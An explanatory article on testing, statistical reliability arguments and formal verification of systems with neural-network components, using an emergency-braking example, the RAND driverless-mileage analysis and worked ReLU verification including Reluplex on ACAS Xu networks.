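# Testing, formal verification and semi-formal methods for systems with machine-learning components

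## What testing and formal verification each establish

Testing and formal verification are two ways of checking that a computer system does what it should. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what its designers intended. Formal verification mathematically proves or disproves that a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input the model allows. A program called a verifier usually carries out most of the analysis. Engineers applied both methods to microchips and aircraft software long before cars contained neural networks, and most of the vocabulary comes from those older fields.

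An emergency braking system might use a neural network to decide whether each camera image of the road shows an obstacle, and a controller to apply the brakes when it does. Testing shows whether the car stopped in time in the runs tried. A proof is needed to show that it must stop in time in every run the designers' assumptions permit, and such a proof comes with conditions that are easy to forget.

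### The network and the loop around it

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple function. This is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a network may have anywhere from a few hundred to hundreds of billions of them. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so a reviewer who opens the file finds numbers, with no line of code that defines, for example, an obstacle.

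In the brake, the network is a component, a part engineers can examine separately, and the system is the whole arrangement. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such a system from a model of the physical parts (the "plant", here the car), a model of the control software, and a model of the environment, meaning whatever acts on the system from outside. Together these form a closed loop. When the brake slows the car, the car's view of the road changes, so the network's earlier answers help determine its next image. Running the same network on a folder of stored photographs is an open-loop evaluation, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

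### System, environment, specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, state the verification problem with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, the specification. The question is whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. In symbols:

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

The sign ∥ joins the two models, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The answer is yes or no. If it is no, the tool typically returns a counterexample, which is a run on which Φ fails. Some tools also return a proof or certificate when the answer is yes.

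For the brake, S contains the camera, the network, the controller and the physics of the car, and E contains the road and the people on it. Φ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. Seshia and his co-authors think such a requirement should be straightforward to write down. It also doesn't refer to the network, which is convenient because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

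The logic is easier to see with the quantifiers written out. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan treat the model M as a function. It takes a starting state x₀ and an input signal u, which varies over time, and returns an output signal y = M(x₀, u). In the brake, x₀ could be the car's speed and distance when a pedestrian appears, and u the pedestrian's movement from then on. Verification has to show that

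for all permitted x₀ and all permitted u, Φ holds of (u, y).

To refute that claim, it is enough to show that

there is a permitted x₀ and a permitted u for which Φ fails.

Testing establishes less than formal verification. In *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016) define testing as determining whether a property holds for finite sets of parameters and inputs, taken from sets that may be infinite.

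### One failure against any number of passes

One bad run disproves a claim about all runs, but good runs prove it only if they cover every possible case. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in well under a second. If every sum is right, the tests prove that the circuit adds correctly.

The brake's camera has too many possible inputs to test them all. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, there are 256^1,800,000 possible images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. The loop processes many images a second. Speeds and distances are worse in principle because they vary continuously. Kapinski and colleagues observe that however many tests engineers run, such a system remains "almost everywhere, untested". The phrase is mathematically exact, since any finite set of points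 in a continuous range has a total length of zero.

A made-up network shows how a failure can hide between tests. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, and three ReLUs:

N(x) = 1000·max(0, x − 0.503) − 2000·max(0, x − 0.504) + 1000·max(0, x − 0.505)

The specification is that N(x) stays below 0.5. A conscientious tester tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and gets exactly 0 all 101 times. At x = 0.504 the output is 1. Someone who looks at the formula can do better with less effort. The ReLUs switch on at three points, so the graph consists of four straight pieces, and a straight piece reaches its maximum at one of its ends. Evaluating N at 0, 0.503, 0.504, 0.505 and 1 therefore covers the entire interval, and it turns up the violation. The advantage came from using the structure of the network and not just its answers. (Real networks have vastly more pieces, which is where the trouble starts.)

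Passed tests are still evidence, and if the tester draws the runs at random from the conditions of use, the tester can use statistics to quantify how strong that evidence is. A failed test does not always refute the universal claim that every permitted run satisfies Φ. The run may have broken an assumption in E, for example if a pedestrian drops from a bridge onto the bonnet, or the program that judged the run may have a bug. But a permitted run that actually violates Φ refutes the claim, however many later runs pass.

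Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan point out that many verification procedures make a best-effort search for a proof, and that the result may be inconclusive when they find none. The same is true of a procedure that searches for a counterexample and finds none. People quite often take a missing counterexample as a sign of safety, but this is no more justified than taking a missing proof as proof of danger, which they rarely do.

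### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound but treat completeness as optional. Their reason is Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide, for every program, whether the program is correct. A tool must therefore rely on human help, handle only some class of programs, or sometimes reject a correct program or never finish. The theorem does not rule out complete verifiers for ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks, and such verifiers exist, because the computation in these networks passes through a fixed number of layers and stops.

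In complete verification, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe it in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, the verifier turns the network and the negation of the specification into one set of constraints and gives them to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network satisfies the specification. These methods scale badly to large networks.

Incomplete methods replace the exact network with a simpler approximation that includes everything the network can do and usually some things it cannot. If the approximation satisfies the specification, so does the network. If it does not, the violation may come from the network or only from the approximation, and the verifier may have to report "unknown". A complete verifier that runs out of time also reports "unknown". The result is therefore a normal one in this field, and it is not evidence that the network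 is safe or unsafe.

### A proof is about a model

A verifier always proves properties of a model, so any error in the model carries over to the proof. Urban and Miné note that the guarantees of model checking, which explores every state of a finite model, hold for the model and not for the original system. The difference between the two can be as small as rounding. Some tools reason about ideal real numbers, for example, while a car's computer uses floating-point numbers of limited precision. Other tools rely on implicit assumptions about the program that someone has to check by other means. Urban and Miné ask that tools make such limits explicit.

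For the brake, the larger gap is probably in E, the environment model. If E limits pedestrians to 3 metres per second, the proof does not cover someone running at 5. If E is widened to allow everything, some pedestrian can always step out too late for any brake to help. Seshia and colleagues warn that over-broad environment models for autonomous driving are likely to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Narrowing E too far lets unsafe systems pass verification, including a car with no brakes if E contains no pedestrians.

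Many specifications therefore take what *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system guarantees certain behaviour if its surroundings meet certain conditions. The guarantee may not hold if those assumptions are wrong. *Semi-Formal Verification* (Mony, 2020), a university lecture on checking digital circuits, lists accidental over-constraint of the environment as one reason to measure coverage even when a formal tool is supposed to have explored everything. Φ can be wrong too. The minimum-distance rule applies only while the car is moving, so a car that never moves satisfies it.

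A test on a real car avoids some of these difficulties because it includes the real lens and rounding errors. But test conditions can still differ from those of normal use. Kapinski and colleagues note that running an engine in a test cell is different from driving the vehicle on a busy highway. A test in simulation relies on a model, like a proof, so it is subject to the model's errors, but it doesn't cover all the cases that a proof does.

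### Semi-formal methods

Semi-formal methods fall between testing and formal verification: they use formal specifications but do not check every scenario. Engineers write the requirement Φ precisely enough for a program to decide whether a given run violates it. Often they also define the scenarios formally, for example by stating that a pedestrian appears between 5 and 40 metres ahead, walks at 0.5 to 3 metres per second, and may have the sun behind them at any height. A program then samples scenarios at random, or uses earlier runs to guess where a failure is likely, and stops when its budget runs out. Any violation it finds is a genuine counterexample, at least within the simulation. If it finds none, it has not proved that the system satisfies Φ in every scenario.

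Falsification, a directed search for a violating run, is the main example. Kapinski and colleagues call its difference from testing subtle. A tester checks a given finite list of cases, while a falsifier searches for a violation anywhere in a set that may be infinite. They place falsification near the middle of a spectrum that they admit is subjective. Plain simulation is at one end, because it works on models of any size but shows only one behaviour at a time. Model checking and theorem proving are at the other end, because they cover every behaviour but cannot handle physical models of even moderate complexity.

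The term "semi-formal" comes from chip design, where simulation missed rare errors and exhaustive proof could not handle full-sized circuits. Dill (1998) asked *What's Between Simulation and Formal Verification?* Santarini (2001), in *Semiformal tools to speed tests*, reported on four vendors selling such tools in a market worth about $3 million a year. Some engineers called the tools "dumbed-down model checking". One vendor's tool saved states reached in ordinary simulation and began a formal search from each, looking for inputs that would break a stated rule.

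*An Experience of Complex Design Validation*, by Agbaria, Carmi and colleagues, gives an example from Intel of a queue that takes 200 clock cycles to fill. The engineers want to check the control logic when the queue is full. Bounded model checking examines every input sequence up to a given length, but the number of sequences grows so fast that checking 200 cycles may be infeasible. The user therefore sets waypoints at which the queue is a quarter, half and three-quarters full. The tool finds an input sequence that reaches one waypoint, then starts a new search from there to the next. This reduces the time needed from exponential in the number of cycles to roughly linear.

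The method found more bugs, some of them critical, in two processor blocks that the Intel team believed were mature after many weeks of checking. It can still miss a bug that lies off the chosen route. The team found that following a single route was likely to miss rare bugs, so they had the tool follow several in parallel. They say that failing to find a bug does not guarantee that the design is correct.

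The term "semi-formal" has never had a settled meaning. Gajski and Abdi (2003) apply "semi-formal methods" to simulation that uses symbolic expressions in place of specific input values. In *A Survey of Hybrid Techniques for Functional Verification*, Bhadra, Abadir and colleagues use the word "hybrid" and note that any mixture of formal and informal methods remains incomplete, meaning that it can miss errors. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" for any verification technique that uses some aspect of formal methods, including simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification with best-effort heuristics. They mention "semi-formal verification" only as a name that others sometimes give to such methods.

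When "formal verification" is used broadly, it can mean either a proof or a search that found no bugs, and this ambiguity is a problem because the phrase may be used in a safety argument. The broad usage has some justification, since writing the specification is a large part of the work and the methods share many tools. Knowing the kind of software used does not remove the ambiguity, because the Intel tool used only formal engines and was still not exhaustive. Anyone who reads that a system has undergone "formal verification" therefore needs to know whether the exploration covered every permitted run of the model.

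| | Testing | Semi-formal methods | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The system or a simulation of it, a finite list of inputs, and some way to judge each result | A model that can run, a formal requirement, often a formal description of the permitted scenarios, and a limited budget | Mathematical models S and E, and a formal specification Φ |
| What comes out | A pass or a fail for each input | A violating run, or a report that the search found none | A proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" |
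| What a "pass" means | The system met the requirement on those inputs | The search found no violation within its budget, though one may exist | If the verifier is sound, no run of S in E violates Φ; this carries over to the real system only as far as S and E describe it correctly |

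## What a finite set of tests can show

Developers usually begin testing a neural network on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. They need separate examples because a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still do badly on new data.

Suppose the brake's network gives the wrong answer on 200 of 10,000 held-out images. This 2% error rate estimates how often the network would be wrong on further images drawn in the same way. If the 10,000 images are independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

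An average can hide a group of inputs on which the network always fails. If 50 of the images show a pedestrian at night and the network misses all 50, those misses add only half a percentage point to the error rate. The estimate also applies only to images like the test images, so if the developers took them all in Arizona in summer, they can infer little from the 2% about the error rate in Norway in January. Developers who try forty versions of a network on one test set and keep the best tend to report an error rate that is too low, because part of that version's advantage on the test set is luck.

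### When every test passes

Safety requirements usually concern failure rates far below 2%, and a series of tests may well end with no failures. Such a result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails a test, and suppose that the n tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for another. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would give such a record a probability below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

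(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the borderline is p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below p with the same confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure.

The made-up network N(x) from the previous section breaks its specification for x between 0.5035 and 0.5045, which is one thousandth of the range of x. Each test at a random x therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the violation. A hundred random tests miss it about nine times in ten, and 3,000 miss it about one time in twenty, as the formula predicts. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

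### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to driverless cars by treating each mile as a test. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

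The required mileage depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million miles. Measuring the death rate, rather than just bounding it, takes far more driving. An estimate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars take more miles to measure because they produce fewer failures to count.

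When the RAND report appeared, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. The total through March was more than 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter and has probably passed RAND's figure since.

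This doesn't mean that Waymo has met the RAND condition, which also requires that nobody died. *Data*, a news report on tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death in the record, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

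Driving many miles gives much stronger evidence about more common crashes. Kalra and Paddock expected that a few million miles could settle questions about injuries. Waymo now reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, about 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used federally required crash reports and methods published in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data.

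### A billion hours

The arithmetic was already well known in aviation. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, was disappointed that the RAND report mentions neither of two aerospace papers from almost 25 years earlier.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from an often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating the required rate through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

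Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand without one, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer can be more confident only if some of that confidence comes from a source other than the tests. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing.

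Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a stricter requirement, at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. The testing time in their analysis depends on the number of inputs, so engineers could in theory test a system that receives one input a month to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. They could not shorten the testing this way for a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

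Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much either. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

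### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests resemble its later use. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a 2025 message in which Strigini describes the RAND argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Real projects violate all three assumptions, often without anyone changing the number of tests in the formula to account for this.

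If the brake's network passes on 3,000 consecutive camera frames, the formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. But at 30 frames a second this is less than two minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the drive counts as about ten independent tests, the limit rises to 26%. Cars in a fleet that run the same software are not independent tests either, because one foggy morning can trigger the same fault in every car in the city.

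Software changes are probably the most awkward problem, since developers respond to a failure by changing the system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make reliability worse by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards seems to justify confidence in a fix. Retraining a neural network may alter every parameter, so engineers can't identify parts that stayed the same.

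Waymo pools its miles across software releases. The company points out that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, that earlier research on emergency braking pooled whole manufacturers, and that it assesses each new release by a separate process. Pooling is a reasonable way to assess whether the fleet has reduced crashes so far, but software installed last week has not been tested over all 271 million miles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a case in which the performance of a particular software update mattered. After Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses, the company said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date.

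Conditions change as well. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. According to *Data*, the company paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars drive around construction sites. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about how the cars will handle snow or freeway roadworks. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and there is still no general formula for doing so.

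### Who decides what the right answer is

The calculation so far assumes that someone can tell a pass from a failure. Testers call whatever makes that decision an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Butler and Finelli mention it briefly as a reason why testing an input often takes much longer than running the program on it.

Neural networks make the problem worse because nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels, so developers can't write a program to check the network's answers. Instead, they pay people to label the images, which is slow when a claim needs three million tests. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect yes-or-no network will appear to have a 1% error rate, and testing it on more images labelled the same way won't show that it is perfect. Some images have no agreed answer, such as one in which two pixels of a sleeve stick out from behind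 a van.

The oracle is easier to find for the whole car, because a program can check whether each run keeps the minimum distance in Φ. This is a good reason to write a formal requirement even when nobody intends to prove that the system meets it.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids part of the problem. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input, only how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For the brake, the tester can take an unlabelled photograph of a road and flip it left to right. A road with an obstacle on it still has an obstacle on it in the mirror, so the network should give the same answer to both images:

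N(x) = N(mirror(x)).

If two photographs should get the same answer but the network answers "obstacle" to one and "clear" to the other, at least one answer is wrong. The tester has found a fault without labelling anything, and a program can repeat the check on a million photographs overnight.

Metamorphic testing is only a partial oracle because a network can be consistently wrong. A network that always answers "clear" passes every test that checks whether its answer stays the same when the image is mirrored. The expected relation can also be wrong, since a network that reads road signs should change its answer when an arrow is flipped. Testing more relations rules out more faults, but the tester has to justify each one.

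### Searching for failures

Random tests are good for estimating a failure rate and poor at finding rare failures. A tester who wants a failure can look for one deliberately. In an adversarial attack, the tester starts with an image x that the network classifies correctly and searches for a change δ, too small to matter to a person, that makes the answer wrong. Usually the tester limits the change to each pixel value to some small amount ε. The search then becomes an optimisation problem:

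make the loss L(N(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct answer, and the loss L measures how wrong the output is. Training computes how L changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce L. The attacker uses the same calculus to find how L changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the directions after each one.

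Random noise of the same size hardly ever works as well. The camera image in the previous section has 1.8 million values. Suppose that each affects the network's score with a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, and that ε is 1/255, one brightness level. If the attacker picks every direction correctly, the small effects add up to about 7. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is about 0.005, more than a thousand times less. (Real networks are not this simple, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they behave in a roughly linear way often enough for the attack to work.)

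A successful attack proves that the network can fail within the stated limits. It does not give a failure rate, and it can't be used in the 3/n rule, because the attacker chose the input to cause a failure instead of sampling it from ordinary driving. To find out whether the car would hit anything, engineers have to test the whole system, and they run similar searches for this in simulation.

A failed attack proves very little about whether a violation exists. The made-up network N(x) is flat almost everywhere, so an attacker who starts at x = 0.2 has no slope to follow and misses the violation at x = 0.504. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a similar problem in published research. They examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, and seven relied on making the slopes useless to an attacker. Attacks designed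 to get round this broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers have long measured coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test, because tests can't reveal an error in a line they never run. Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic process every input, and a single image can run all of them.

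DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, measured neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. It searched for inputs that both raised this share and made several networks trained for the same task disagree, so that the disagreement could serve as a test oracle.

Many variants followed, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists criteria from nearly every year since. DeepGauge's k-multisection coverage (2018) divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Its boundary coverage counts how often tests push neurons outside that range. NeuraL Coverage (2023) measures coverage over whole layers.

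High coverage is useful evidence only if tests with higher coverage tend to find more faults, and there is no general reason why they should. The made-up network has three neurons. All three are off at x = 0 and on at x = 1, so two tests achieve full neuron coverage, and the output is 0 both times. A tester could also require the tests to cover every combination of on and off that the network can produce. There are four combinations, and the inputs 0, 0.5031, 0.5049 and 1 cover them all. The outputs are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, all below the limit of 0.5, so these tests also miss the violation.

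The best-known early experiment on real networks, reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), was also discouraging. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified adversarial attacks so that they also raised neuron coverage. The resulting tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural, and led the networks to give a narrower set of answers. That result concerns the original, crude measure, and researchers designed many later criteria to improve on it.

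The later criteria have not settled the debate. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews the paper that introduced NeuraL Coverage and adds its own experiments. Comparing criteria fairly also requires networks with known, realistic faults, and one study the review cites examines how realistic the faults in existing collections are.

Coverage is also harder to measure on large models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation the criteria require before choosing which to evaluate. For one early criterion, the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons and roughly the square of the number of tests. A million neurons and a thousand tests would require on the order of 10^18 steps, and the study leaves this criterion out. Testers can still use coverage to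 make a set of tests more varied, but they have no established way to convert a coverage percentage into a failure rate.

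## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A test evaluates a network at one input, whereas a verifier uses the network's weights to work out what the outputs can be over a whole region of inputs. Most of the steps are school algebra, but verification is difficult because they have to be repeated an enormous number of times.

### The query

A verification query has three parts: a region C of permitted inputs, a network f, and a condition P on the outputs. The verifier has to prove that

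for every x in C, P holds of f(x),

or find an x in C for which P fails.

P can't simply require the right answer, since nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels. According to Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the property that researchers study most is robustness. The standard case is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. For an input a with correct answer k and a tolerance ε, the region C contains every x with

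|xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for each i,

and P requires the network's score for k to be higher than its score for any other answer.

For the brake, a could be a photograph of a man crossing the road, and ε could be one brightness level, 1/255. A proof then shows that no adversarial attack within this limit can succeed on this photograph. The proof doesn't cover the next photograph, in which the man has moved half a metre and the pixels along his outline have changed by far more than one level. Some definitions require only that the answer stay the same, even if it is wrong.

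Other properties fit the same form. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) includes fairness, for example that a loan decision does not change when only the applicant's gender does. Another is equivalence. Proving it would let engineers replace a large network with a smaller one that always gives the same answer.

Verifiers often reduce P to a question about a single number. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, do this by adding a final layer whose output is positive exactly when P holds. The verifier then only has to check whether the smallest possible output is above zero.

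### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is y ≤ 2.5. It is true, since y never exceeds 2, but a verifier has to establish this without being told.

A tester who tries 3,000 random inputs never sees a value above 2, but by the 3/n rule, violations could still fill up to about 0.1% of the input square. An attacker who follows the slope upwards reaches y = 2 and stops there, which proves only that the maximum is at least 2. To prove the specification, the verifier needs an upper bound on y.

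The simplest way to get an upper limit on y is to pass intervals through the network. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This proves that y ≤ 4, but 4 is more than 2.5, so the verifier has to report "unknown". The limit is too high because the intervals do not record that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. h₁ can equal 2 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ can equal 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they cannot both equal 2 at once.

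Linear bounds keep track of some of this dependence. If z can't be negative anywhere in the region, the ReLU is always on and h = z. If z can't be positive, the ReLU is always off and h = 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and its graph has a bend in it. If z lies between l and u, the bent graph never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

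y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The limit of 3 would prove y ≤ 3.5, but the result for y ≤ 2.5 is still "unknown".

The remaining error comes from the bend, and a ReLU is perfectly straight on either side of it. The verifier can therefore split the problem into cases:

- If h₁ is off, then y = h₂ ≤ 2.
- If h₁ is on, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the linear bound on h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This is too high, so the verifier splits again.
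  - If h₂ is also on, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If h₂ is off, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Every input in the square falls under one of the three final cases, so y ≤ 2 everywhere and the specification holds.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the proof needed only three cases because the first one closed early. Closing cases early matters much more for a network with 300 ReLUs, which has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always settle such queries for ReLU networks, because each ReLU can be written as a formula with two cases. But the problem is NP-complete, and all known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. A practical verifier must therefore close most branches long before it has split every neuron.

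### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known success at verifying networks built for a real task. Earlier dedicated verifiers handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Reluplex takes a ReLU network and a set of linear constraints that describe a violation. For the worked network, the constraints would be that both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that y is at least 2.5. Reluplex either returns a counterexample or reports that none exists.

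Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents its input and output by two variables, z and h, and temporarily allows values that violate h = max(0, z). It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then corrects the pairs that violate this equation.

On the worked network, the program might start with both inputs at 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, so that y = 2.5. But z₁ is 0, which doesn't match h₁ = 2. Raising z₁ to 2 forces both inputs to 1 and makes z₂ 0, which doesn't match h₂ = 0.5. Lowering h₂ to 0 reduces y to 2, which breaks the constraint on y. No series of repairs can work, because no counterexample exists, so the program eventually has to split a ReLU into its on and off cases.

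Reluplex splits a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. Each split tightens the limits on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to fix all the others as on or off. If two limits contradict, the program abandons the branch, and it can undo several splits at once if an early one caused the contradiction.

Katz and colleagues tried the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score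 the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors in situations that were not simulated.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. This gave 171 queries, each testing one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 queries, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out on 5. It proved two properties on all 42 networks tested, each requiring that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computation in total, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

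Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that these violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The specification was therefore wrong in these cases. The other counterexample revealed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

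Reluplex could also prove local robustness, but the time this took depended heavily on the size of the region. At one of the five points tested, proving that the advisory stayed the same took about four hours when each input could change by up to 0.1, and six seconds when each could change by up to 0.01. A smaller region usually leaves fewer neurons unstable.

The proofs have two important limits. First, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checked for accumulated rounding errors and corrected them, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". Second, the proofs cover only the networks themselves. They show which advisory a network gives in a range of situations, but not that two aircraft following such advisories will avoid colliding, which Katz and colleagues mention as future work.

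### Turning each ReLU into a yes-or-no choice

A second approach hands the query to a general-purpose optimisation program. In mixed-integer programming, the user writes linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver finds the best solution. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It gives each unstable ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

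h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

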